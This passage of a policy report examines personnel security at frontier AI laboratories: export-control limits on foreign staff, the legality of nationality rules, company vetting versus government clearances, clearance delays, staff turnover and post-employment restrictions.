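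The laboratory would also have to narrow the list, because "continuing contact with nationals" of China would literally cover anyone who regularly has lunch with a Chinese colleague and every Chinese employee who calls family in China. A more useful version would focus on officials, state-linked businesses, financial ties, and relatives whom a government could plausibly use as leverage.

### Information that a model creates on request

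Under a control plan for stored files, someone first decides that a drawing is controlled, then the company puts it in a restricted folder and logs who opens it. A research model's answers can't be classified beforehand because they don't exist until someone asks for them. If a foreign engineer asks an unreleased model to improve a missile's guidance system, the answer might count as ITAR technical data, but the engineer will have read it before anyone can classify it. A conventional access log would show only that the engineer used the model.

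*Just Security* recommends logging prompts and outputs, which would also give the company the records it needs to report a violation to the government. Logging can't undo a release of controlled information, however. A filter could hold suspicious answers until someone checks them, but deciding whether an answer is controlled takes legal and technical judgment, partly because the rules exempt published information. That exemption covers an answer that repeats a textbook, but it might not cover a working design that the model puts together from several textbooks.

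The problem is worst in evaluations of weapons knowledge or hacking, because evaluators try to get the kind of answer the rules restrict. A product engineer who uses an unreleased model to tidy code will rarely see anything controlled.

### When a license is still needed

If a job involves controlled information, the company needs a license for each foreign person in that job, unless an exception applies. The application includes the employee's résumé, which officials check for signs of diversion risk. Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines also call for a letter of explanation and a technology control plan. Until the license arrives, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

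Chinese nationals are the hardest case for export control. China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. The EAR has exceptions that let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology, but none like them for Chinese nationals. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so even an engineer with no troubling contacts would expect a refusal. A Canadian citizen who gave up Chinese citizenship could face the same problem, because the ITAR counts past citizenships.

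A laboratory can't always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. *Just Security* suggests that developers may have to exclude some employees from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as certain biological or nuclear evaluations, but not from using models in general. This restriction is much narrower than the June order, but an evaluation team could still lose some of its best biologists.

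### The case for considering nationality

The best argument for limits on foreign nationals is that their home governments can coerce them even if they are honest and loyal. A government can refuse to renew a passport, stop relatives from leaving the country or threaten a parent's job, and an American employer can do little to protect an employee's family abroad. Chinese law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work.

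The pressure may also begin years after hiring, and an engineer under threat has good reason to hide it. A contacts test that depends on candid answers is therefore weakest in the most serious cases, whereas an employer can at least verify citizenship.

The known cases lend this some support. Linwei Ding, who stole from Google, is a Chinese national, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, is a Saudi with alleged ties to his country's royal family. But neither case involves a known threat to relatives, and two foreign defendants are not very surprising in an industry with so many foreign researchers.

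How much it would help to ban nationals of countries of concern depends on how much more likely they are than other staff to be malicious. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers, 300 of whom are nationals of those countries. If one in 1,000 of the 300 is malicious, and one in 10,000 of the other 1,700, the expected number of malicious insiders is 0.3 among the 300 and 0.17 among the rest. A ban would then remove 64% of the expected malicious insiders. If the 300 were only twice as likely as their colleagues to be malicious, at one in 5,000, a ban would remove 26%. In both cases, nearly everyone excluded would be innocent. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Herbig's records of American spies can't be used to estimate it because they leave out foreigners.

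### What a ban would miss, and what it would cost

Aldrich Ames, John Walker and Ana Belen Montes were all American citizens, so a citizens-only rule would have let them in. It would also let in a naturalized engineer whose parents still live in Shanghai, even though the argument about leverage centers on relatives. The North Korean remote workers posed as Americans, so a company that preferred citizens might have been more likely to hire them.

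Excluded researchers also keep what they know. In 1950 the US government suspected Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile program. After the June order, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would return to China, according to Fortune (2026). The order lasted 18 days, too short to test his prediction. But China recruits such researchers through state programs, and any who returned would bring algorithmic insights that American companies could not take back.

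A ban could also create some of the risk it was meant to reduce. Foreign researchers who stayed would have a new grievance against their employer, and they might be less willing to report an approach from their own government if they expected to lose their access for doing so.

### What employers may and may not do

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. It makes an exception for limits based on citizenship or immigration status that a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires. According to the Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), export rules don't qualify for this exception because neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains any hiring requirement. Employers sometimes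 assume that these rules do qualify.

| Step | Acceptable | Likely to break the law |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising a job | Explaining that "US persons" include more than citizens | Limiting the job to citizens because it involves controlled items |
| Checking status | Asking staff whose jobs involve controlled items, and saying why | Combining the check with Form I-9, the form for permission to work |
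| Green card holders | Giving them the same access as citizens | Demanding a foreign passport as a condition of employment |
| Foreign persons | Seeking a license, or keeping controlled items from them under a plan | Using export rules as a reason to reject them |

The Justice Department enforces these rules. A settlement described by the National Law Review required General Motors to stop demanding foreign passports from permanent residents.

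People on temporary visas have less protection than the table suggests. The Act's ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't cover them, so they depend mainly on the rules against national-origin discrimination, which also appear in the Civil Rights Act. A company can often refuse to hire anyone who needs a visa, but turning away Chinese visa holders while accepting British ones would be much harder to defend.

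For 18 days, Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic a legal reason to keep foreign persons away from two models, but not to exclude green card holders. A developer that chose on its own to reserve a model for citizens would have no government order to cite. Searching I-9 files would also be a risky way to meet another 90-minute deadline, because the Justice Department says employers should generally use those files only to check permission to work. A developer would need to record separately, in advance, which people in the relevant jobs are foreign persons.

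A contacts test is easier to defend if the company applies it to everyone in a sensitive job, citizens included. It would still flag Chinese-born employees far more often than others, and some of them could reasonably suspect that they were really flagged for their origin. The company should therefore record which contact or conduct led to each refusal, and check whether it has given access to other employees with similar ties.

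## Company schemes or government clearances

A company running a contacts test mostly has to ask employees whom they are in contact with, whereas an intelligence agency may already have files on those contacts. People disagree about how useful these files are and what developers and their staff should give up to benefit from them.

### Three answers

One answer is to keep ordinary background checks and focus on making trust less necessary, such as by ensuring that no one person can copy the weights. *AI Security Priorities* leaned this way. Its experts' ten most important projects included secure hardware for running models and storing weights, but not background checks. A more political version, which Arnold (2025) summarizes and rejects in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, is that companies don't need onerous regulation because they already want to avoid technical catastrophes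 and Chinese domination.

The SL5 Standard takes a second approach, in which the company investigates its staff and sorts them into Sensitivity Levels. Just Security defends company vetting as a way for American laboratories to keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. A company can start such a scheme without waiting for Congress and can include people who aren't citizens. But even the SL5 Standard expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against sophisticated adversaries, which may be why its working draft allows a government partnership instead.

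Arnold, a political scientist, wants the government to do the vetting, at least for the most dangerous models. He compares the labs that build these to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs. Under his plan, low-risk models would remain unregulated, while developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information and keep the weights secret. For high-risk models, he proposes government-audited data centers, a new classification system that treats models and the methods behind them as state secrets, and federal vetting and clearance of staff. A White House task force would set the risk thresholds, using factors such as how well a model plans strategically and whether it keeps its goals under adversarial pressure.

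David Feith, a former State Department official, makes a related argument about counterintelligence. During the Cold War, much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and classified programs, but a large share is now in private companies. Feith expects Chinese intelligence to follow it there, so he wants American agencies to do the same. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise treat laboratory security as the government's responsibility rather than a private business decision.

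### What a company cannot find out

A US intelligence agency might know that an engineer draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military, but the employer can't search the agency's records. This example comes from *Written Testimony* (Lyons, 2026), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Tom Lyons worked for the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities protect their technology. He told the committee that foreign organizations have no general duty to disclose state backing or participation in government talent programs, so companies hire without this information.

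A company also has little power to compel honest answers. It can turn away an applicant who refuses to fill in a form, or dismiss an employee who lied on one. A clearance applicant can also refuse, by withdrawing, but lying to a federal investigator can be a crime. The threat of prosecution presumably makes some people more candid, although Benjamin Bishop, the Pacific Command contractor, still disguised his girlfriend's name on his disclosure forms.

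According to Lyons, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires employers to disclose a background check in writing, get the applicant's consent and let the applicant receive a copy of the completed report. He argues that this effectively prevents companies from doing counterintelligence assessments, because they shouldn't share an assessment with the person it describes.

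By Lyons's own description, though, the law permits such a check but doesn't let the company keep it secret from the applicant. This helps most applicants, since someone whom an investigator has confused with a namesake in Shenzhen can point out the mistake. But the rare applicant who does work for a foreign intelligence service would also learn what the company knows, and perhaps how it found out.

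Lyons asked Congress to override the California statute with federal law and to let technology companies check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence". The government normally applies that test to companies. He also proposed mandatory counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which would reach far beyond AI.

Overriding all of California's statute would be excessive, since it also covers checks on tenants and insurance applicants. A narrower law could let employers withhold only counterintelligence findings, and only for jobs with access to weights or helpful-only models. An outside reviewer could then check the withheld findings for errors. Preempting California's law might not be enough, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires employers to give people a copy of an outside firm's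 report before rejecting them because of it.

Lyons also proposes two measures that may be more useful than secret checks. The first would make it a crime to knowingly take money from organizations that the government has designated as fronts for economic espionage, which would give employers grounds to dismiss someone without proving theft. The second would offer protection to researchers who report that China is coercing them. This would help honest employees whose relatives are under threat, who are the hardest case for a contacts test.

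### What a clearance requires today

A company can get government clearances for its staff only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and the work requires access to classified information. The company also needs a facility clearance, which means the government has found it fit to hold classified work. To grant one, the government looks at foreign ownership and requires certain senior managers, including the top executive, to hold clearances themselves. The company must also appoint a Facility Security Officer to run its security program.

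Most AI research is unclassified and done in ordinary offices. An unreleased model may be dangerous, but if nothing about it is classified, no agency has grounds to sponsor a clearance for the engineer who fine-tunes it, and the office needs no facility clearance.

A developer could get some staff cleared by taking on classified contracts. But to have 300 people cleared, it would need classified work for about 300 people, and the government would be clearing them for that work, regardless of their other duties. Requiring clearances would also exclude much of the research staff. Under Executive Order 12968 (1995), only US citizens are eligible, with limited exceptions for people with rare skills. A Chinese researcher with a green card, whom export law treats like a citizen, would usually be ineligible.

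The alternative is new legal authority. Arnold's classification system would solve the problem by making the models secret. *AI Security Priorities* describes a milder option, in which the government would run selected parts of the clearance process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. That option would not require citizenship unless Congress added that requirement.

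| | Ordinary checks and technical limits | Company-run scheme | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Employer | Employer | Government adjudicator |
| Intelligence records | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of the job | Loss of the job | Possible prosecution |
| Noncitizens | Eligible | Eligible | Rarely eligible |
| New law needed | No | Perhaps, to keep findings secret | For most AI research, yes |

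### Two proposals for federal help

*AI Security Priorities* recommends that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most clearance investigations, help AI companies obtain facility clearances. It also calls for research into which parts of the clearance system a private employer could lawfully use. Separately, the NSA's AI Security Center would give companies unclassified descriptions of how foreign states approach laboratory staff.

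The experts were only modestly enthusiastic about government-supported background checks, which came tenth for cost-effectiveness. This measure divides a project's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of existing efforts plus one, so a project can rank well partly because few people are working on it. The organizers converted the importance ratings to points, with a 5 out of 5 counting as 100, a 4 as 10 and a 1 as minus 10. Background checks averaged 24.2 points, against 46.9 for a national strategy to deter theft. These averages imply that between about 16% and 31% of the raters must have given background checks the top mark. The raters also disagreed more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.13 on the original five-point scale, against an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

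In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo asks the government to develop ways to protect AI systems from the most capable states before those protections are needed. Companies wouldn't have to adopt them all at once. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency on screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, which Nevo acknowledges may require exceptions to employment law. The plan would also speed up clearances for key people in industry so they could receive classified warnings. That is a much smaller task than vetting everyone who can use a dangerous model, and the Department of Homeland Security has already sponsored clearances for people at critical infrastructure companies for the same purpose.

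Sella Nevo's reasons for involving the government concern incentives as well as information. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. *AI Security Priorities* makes a similar argument and estimates that companies could reach SL4 in two or three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. The agreement between the two proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nevo also led RAND's original report on weights and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*.

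Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for screening private employees. Under its rules, the companies that run nuclear power plants vet anyone who needs unescorted access. They check identity, employment, credit and reputation, and arrange a psychological assessment, while the FBI compares fingerprints with its criminal records. The company decides, and anyone it refuses can ask for a review. This falls between a company scheme and a government clearance, and seems a better model for AI than either. An AI version would have to go further, though, because criminal records seldom reveal ties to a foreign intelligence service.

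### What Washington has done so far

President Trump ordered the defense secretary, the energy secretary and the heads of two intelligence offices to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. The partnerships "may" include help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint security tests. The agencies could therefore leave vetting out, and companies could decline to take part. The memorandum creates no new authority to investigate people who don't handle classified information, and doesn't require the agencies to publish their agreements with companies.

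*AI Security Priorities* pointed to section 1627 of the Senate's version of the 2026 defense bill as an example of how a law could address insider threats at AI companies. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the section would set physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems the government buys. The final act, which became law in December 2025, does not include that section, but section 1513 covers the same subject and appears to be its successor.

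Section 1513 does less about laboratory staff than its origins suggest. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a security framework and apply it to companies that develop or host AI for the department. The framework must cover insider threats, but the wording refers to the department's own workforce. It must also give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems, while taking into account the drawbacks of slowing development. Contractors could face personnel rules as a result, though Congress didn't require any. The section applies only to AI that the department acquires and the components behind it, so it usually wouldn't cover a research model that a company keeps for itself.

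Section 6601 of the act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Arnold had wanted Congress to give the center a similar task as a first step.

In a letter published in April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked AI companies how they vet and monitor people with privileged access, how many such people they have, and whether they believe they can protect their weights from China. A regulator would need the answers before it could decide how many people to vet, but companies could answer the letter as vaguely as they liked.

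Later federal measures have concentrated on models. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None is about vetting staff. An auditor could examine a company's vetting if the company counted it as a control, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The administration also has a framework for handling new frontier models, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not released the text as of mid-October. The public therefore can't tell whether the framework covers staff.

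### Whether states target AI companies

The case for government vetting starts with the claim that foreign states are trying to get into AI laboratories, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* consistently reported active targeting. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee the same in July 2026 and added that American agencies had not kept up. Many of those making this claim work in counterintelligence or sell protection against spies. They may well be right, but they are also the people most likely to notice the threat and to benefit from attention to it.

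It is much less certain how often states do this through staff. Lyons estimates that the Justice Department brings ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, out of thousands of incidents, but gives no source for the larger number. Linwei Ding apparently started stealing before he had backers and looked for them as he went, unlike an agent planted or recruited by an intelligence service. This matters for vetting because a thief working alone may not appear in any intelligence file until after the theft.

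### Whether only a government can catch them

A government has a clear advantage over a company in detecting some insiders. It may know that an applicant's former employer is a front company, or that an engineer's friend is an intelligence officer. It can also check an identity against official records, which would have made it harder for the North Korean workers to use stolen names.

Companies detected most of the known AI cases through their own logs, cameras and software. An agency that looked only at an employee's finances and foreign contacts wouldn't see files leaving a laptop. Governments also don't reliably catch spies in their own ranks, as Ana Belen Montes showed by spying for Cuba for 17 years.

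Agencies can also share some of what they know without issuing clearances. They can describe a foreign service's recruiting methods or warn a company about a particular front organization. Warning a company about a named employee is harder, because the agency may prefer to keep watching the person, and the employer could reveal the investigation by suddenly cutting off their access.

### How much better government vetting would have to be

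The research on American spies doesn't show how many insiders a clearance process stops. Even if clearances stop more insiders than a company scheme does, a developer could benefit more from giving fewer people dangerous access.

Suppose 300 people have access to a developer's most sensitive systems, and one in 1,000 such people is malicious. Suppose also that a company scheme stops 30% of malicious insiders and a government investigation stops 50%. Both percentages are guesses and may be too high. New technical limits could reduce the number of people who need that access from 300 to 60.

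| People with dangerous access | Vetting | Expected malicious insiders who remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | 0.30 |
| 300 | Company scheme | 0.21 |
| 300 | Government investigation | 0.15 |
| 60 | Company scheme | 0.04 |
| 60 | Government investigation | 0.03 |

In this example, government vetting of all 300 people would have to stop 86% of malicious insiders to match what the company achieves by cutting access and vetting the remaining 60 itself. This supports the argument for putting effort into technical limits first.

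The calculation assumes that the limits work and that the remaining 60 people are no more likely to be malicious than the others. A foreign intelligence service that learned who they were would concentrate on them, so the risk they pose would probably rise. They are also few enough for an agency to investigate without overwhelming the vetting system. Technical limits therefore make government vetting less urgent for most staff but more useful for the few who still have the most dangerous access.

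### Who would decide who works on AI

A government refusal could bar an engineer from every frontier developer in the country, while an engineer rejected by one company can apply to another. American courts rarely question the merits of a clearance decision, and under the adjudicative guidelines an unresolved doubt could be enough to end a career. That standard may be reasonable for access to government secrets, but it is harder to justify for a field of private research that was open to almost anyone until recently.

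Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, accepts these drawbacks for high-risk models because he thinks the dangers of theft and sabotage are greater. But what counts as high-risk could change. In December 2026 the NSA was considering rules that could require clearances for AI work on cryptography and let the agency see findings first, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in the area. Cryptography is a special case because a discovery could expose secrets that governments and banks protect today. But much of it is mathematics that researchers at universities and in other countries can pursue without American permission.

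The government is also a customer and sometimes an opponent of the companies whose staff it would vet. In NSPM-11, which also offers help with vetting, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The government had already shown in June that it could take two models away from Anthropic's foreign staff in 90 minutes. A company in a dispute with an administration would have reason to worry if that administration also controlled its researchers' access to their work.

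An arrangement like the one at nuclear plants would reduce this power by leaving the decision to the employer and giving rejected employees a right to review. Congress could also require agencies to give their reasons to a cleared reviewer when they couldn't give them to the employee. But few companies would hire someone for their most dangerous work after a federal agency had warned against it.

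## Hiring, turnover and the cost of delay

Government clearances take months, and frontier developers grow so fast that most of their staff are new. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). On average, its headcount doubled every eight or nine months. Even if nobody had left, more than four in five employees would have been there for less than 21 months. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of 2026.

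The clearance system developed around employers whose staff stay for decades. At the CIA, careers of twenty years or more, such as Aldrich Ames's, were normal. An agency can justify investigating someone for most of a year if it expects to keep them that long. It also has supervisors and colleagues who have known the person long enough to notice a change. At a company where most people arrived last year, few would know whether a colleague's odd hours or sudden wealth were out of character.

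### Movement between the developers

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most detailed recent figures on staff movement, which come from the data company Zeki. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It left out managers, executives, interns and nontechnical staff, and may have missed people without public profiles.

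The best retention figures are older ones from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which drew them from its database of more than 650 million professionals. They show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire (2026) did not update the figures for individual AI companies.

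| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires for each person who left | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Meta | Not given | 3 (2025) | 64% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 hires per departure in the spring of 2023. The ratio falls when hiring slows as well as when more people leave, so its decline somewhat overstates the rise in departures. Where people go matters more for security. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% went directly to a competitor. An earlier comparison in Fortune (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse.

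There are no comparable figures for xAI, but nine of the eleven people who founded it with Elon Musk had left by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). One of them had been running its main project on AI agents for only a few weeks. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since SpaceX acquired the company.

Turnover among ordinary staff looks less dramatic. If the same share of people leave every year, Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80% means about 11% leave annually, and OpenAI's 67% means about 18%. SignalFire puts the rate for engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. These developers are unusual mainly in how many people they hire and how often their most senior staff move to rivals.

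### How long a clearance takes

For people in private industry, a first Top Secret clearance now takes an average of 243 days, or about eight months. ClearanceJobs breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, the decision on whether to grant the clearance. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 59 for the investigation. Adjudication takes longer than the investigation in both cases.

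Some published figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, an official update for spring 2026, reports investigation times of 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. These figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. Jones concludes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the agency has no single processing time, because it publishes five that cover different parts of the process.

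| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | 40 days | 60 days |
| Investigation only, all industry cases | 59 days | 97 days |
| Whole process, across government, late 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process, all industry cases | 197 days | 243 days |

An employer waiting for someone to start should use the bottom row, but with some caution. Jones noticed that the council had changed the figure from 104 days to 92 without explanation. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a recruitment blog, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that 86% of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate and that a third of the data was off by more than 20%. GAO has also found that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process, and that average Top Secret times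 lengthened between 2022 and 2025.

The backlog fell from roughly 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024 to 98,000 in January 2026, then climbed above 152,000 by that summer. Part of the rise came from continuous vetting, where alerts that need an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 cases in one quarter. A developer that copies continuous vetting risks a similar backlog, because someone has to follow up each alert. Contractors told officials that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new program, and that the government gives no deadline for resolving it. AI researchers change teams often, so a backlog inside a company would hold up people it had already approved.

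The government could probably handle the AI companies' cases. If a developer sent it 200 people a month, about 640 of them would be under investigation at any time, equal to less than half a percent of the current backlog. The delay would be a far bigger problem for the developer than the extra work would be for the government.

### Two hundred hires a month

Suppose a developer hires 200 people a month into vetted roles, and each waits eight months for a decision before starting the sensitive work. Once the system settles down, the number waiting is

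200 × 8 = 1,600 people

If each person stays for two years, the wait takes up a third of their time at the company. The developer would have 4,800 people in these roles, of whom only 3,200 could do the work it hired them for.

Idle staff at these companies are expensive. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or at least $590,000 per person, much of it in stock. At that rate, 1,600 people would cost more than $150 million a month while they waited. If hiring kept pace with Anthropic's recent growth, the number of people joining the queue each month would nearly double during one person's wait.

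However, two of the assumptions are harsher than the evidence supports. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 208 a month over the 21 months to September 2026, counting every kind of job, so assuming 200 a month into vetted roles means assuming that almost everyone is vetted. The assumed typical stay of two years is also too short. If staff kept leaving at the rates in SignalFire's figures, the average stay would be about five years at OpenAI and about nine at Anthropic. An eight-month wait would then take up 13% of the average stay at OpenAI and 7% at Anthropic. Neither company has been large for long enough to confirm those averages.

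A better argument against an eight-month wait is that staff may have a new model for less than eight months before it launches. They had GPT-4 for about six months and Mythos Preview for only six weeks. A biologist hired to test such a model would get permission after the tests were over. The delay would matter less for the next model, because approval for a tier carries over, but the company would have missed the biologist's work on the first one.

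The developer can shrink the problem considerably by deeply vetting only the tenth of new hires who need the top tier, or by letting people start with limited access after a quick check. The government's target for such preliminary decisions is 45 days for most high-risk cases by late 2028, so the table below uses a month and a half.

| Arrangement | Waiting for a final decision | Unable to start sensitive work |
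|---|---|---|
| All 200 hires vetted deeply, no early access | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| All 200 vetted deeply, limited access after six weeks | 1,600 | 300 |
| Top tier only, 20 a month, no early access | 160 | 160 |
| Top tier only, limited access after six weeks | 160 | 30 |

Early access is normal in government. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Early access still carries a security risk. In the second row, 1,300 people work on preliminary approval at any time, and if one in 1,000 is malicious, the developer should expect at least one among them. In the last row, only 130 people work on preliminary approval. Cutting the number of roles that need deep vetting therefore reduces both delay and risk, whereas early access reduces delay but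 adds risk.

A company that ran its own vetting scheme could also shorten adjudication, which accounts for more than half of the wait for a Top Secret clearance. With enough trained adjudicators, it could decide most cases within days of finishing the checks, but it would have to hire them in a market where experienced investigators are already scarce.

Starting vetting earlier would help too. LawAI, a legal research group, proposes a reserve corps of AI experts whom the government would clear before any crisis, because hiring and clearing them afterward would take too long. While its engineers are doing ordinary work, a developer could similarly vet those who might later join a sensitive team.

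Developers could also accept one another's vetting decisions. When a vetted person moves between parts of the Pentagon, the new office can take up to two days to accept the earlier decision. A researcher moving from DeepMind to Anthropic would have to go through vetting again. A shared scheme would save the most time for people who change employers most often, but an error in one company's file would affect them at every company in the scheme. The companies would also need legal advice, since Google, Apple and others settled a federal antitrust case in 2010 over agreements not to recruit one another's staff.

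### What people take with them

When someone leaves cleared government work, a security officer debriefs them, collects their badge and documents, and reminds them that their nondisclosure agreement doesn't expire. Revealing the secrets they learned can remain a crime for the rest of their life. Former CIA officers must submit relevant writing for review before publishing it. But a cleared engineer can usually leave one defense contractor and start at another the next week, because the secrets belong to the government and both companies follow its rules.

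AI companies don't have that arrangement. The organization most likely to hire a departing researcher is also the one their old employer most wants to keep its methods from. California, where several frontier developers are based, has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, state law has also targeted noncompetes signed elsewhere. An engineer can therefore move directly from one San Francisco laboratory to another with everything they remember.

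Trade-secret law covers some of this gap. A company can sue over copied files, and a judge can order a former employee not to use them. Federal law doesn't let a judge block someone from a job merely because of what they know, and California courts have rejected the theory that a person who takes a similar job will inevitably reveal their former employer's secrets. xAI won its temporary order against Xuechen Li after alleging that he had copied files. It would have had a much weaker case against a researcher who remembered secrets but copied nothing.

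Some employers pay departing staff to wait before joining a rival. British courts enforce noncompetes they consider reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some London staff on paid leave for up to a year. This works because AI methods go out of date quickly. When DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers in 2025, it presumably expected them to lose much of their value to competitors in that time. At Anthropic's average personnel cost, six months of leave would cost about $600,000 per person, which is affordable for a few dozen people. In California, the employee would have to agree to the leave, and a rival could offer them more money to start immediately.

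The SL5 Standard imposes post-employment restrictions only at SenL-5, the tier for custodians of model weights. This is odd, because a former custodian can't have memorized two terabytes of weights, while a researcher in a lower tier may remember the training recipe that produced them. Any rule that kept former custodians from working for a competitor would also conflict with California's ban on noncompete agreements. Duties to keep secrets, return equipment and report approaches from foreign governments would be easier to enforce, and could reasonably cover the researchers as well.

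Outside evaluators pose a similar problem because they have inside access to one developer and may later work for another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for assessors from four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research.

It is unclear how much of this movement harms anyone except the former employer. Many economists credit California's ban with helping Silicon Valley to innovate, and a method that passes from one well-protected American developer to another hasn't reached a foreign state. The greater risk is that it passes somewhere less secure. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three prominent colleagues to launch a start-up. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studied laboratory security with the US State Department, told The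 Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller laboratories. Strict security at the largest developers would protect their insights only until the people who devised them left to start new companies.

### Habits that vetting would change

Gladstone's other findings show how far the industry's working practices were from those of cleared work two years ago. Insiders described colleagues taking their laptops to work at a nearby Starbucks, and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. One security official reportedly saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. Gladstone didn't attribute these stories to particular companies, and OpenAI at least has since added turnstiles and closed-off areas. But a researcher who joined in 2023 may still regard working from a café as part of the job. The upper security levels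 that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would rule this out, and some of the measures might take years to prepare.

Losing the chance to publish is more serious for people who come from universities, because papers are how they build a reputation outside the company. DeepMind's tougher review of papers coincided with a fall in its share of research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. They may be right, but current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also turned from open-ended science toward its Gemini products. Many of those who left went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish little about how they train their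 best models. People who left mainly to publish freely would have been more likely to go to a university.

### Whether scientists avoid cleared work

Nobody seems to have measured how many scientists turn down jobs because they require a clearance. LawAI judges that the clearance rules shrink the pool of candidates, because many AI experts in America aren't citizens, which usually makes them ineligible, and because the standards on drug use may disqualify or discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley. Its report concerns temporary government service, where low pay and conflict-of-interest rules also put people off, so it can't show how much the clearance itself matters.

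A company scheme in California would avoid part of the drug problem because state law generally forbids employers to ask applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. A "Private SF-86" in San Francisco would have to omit the question about past cannabis use.

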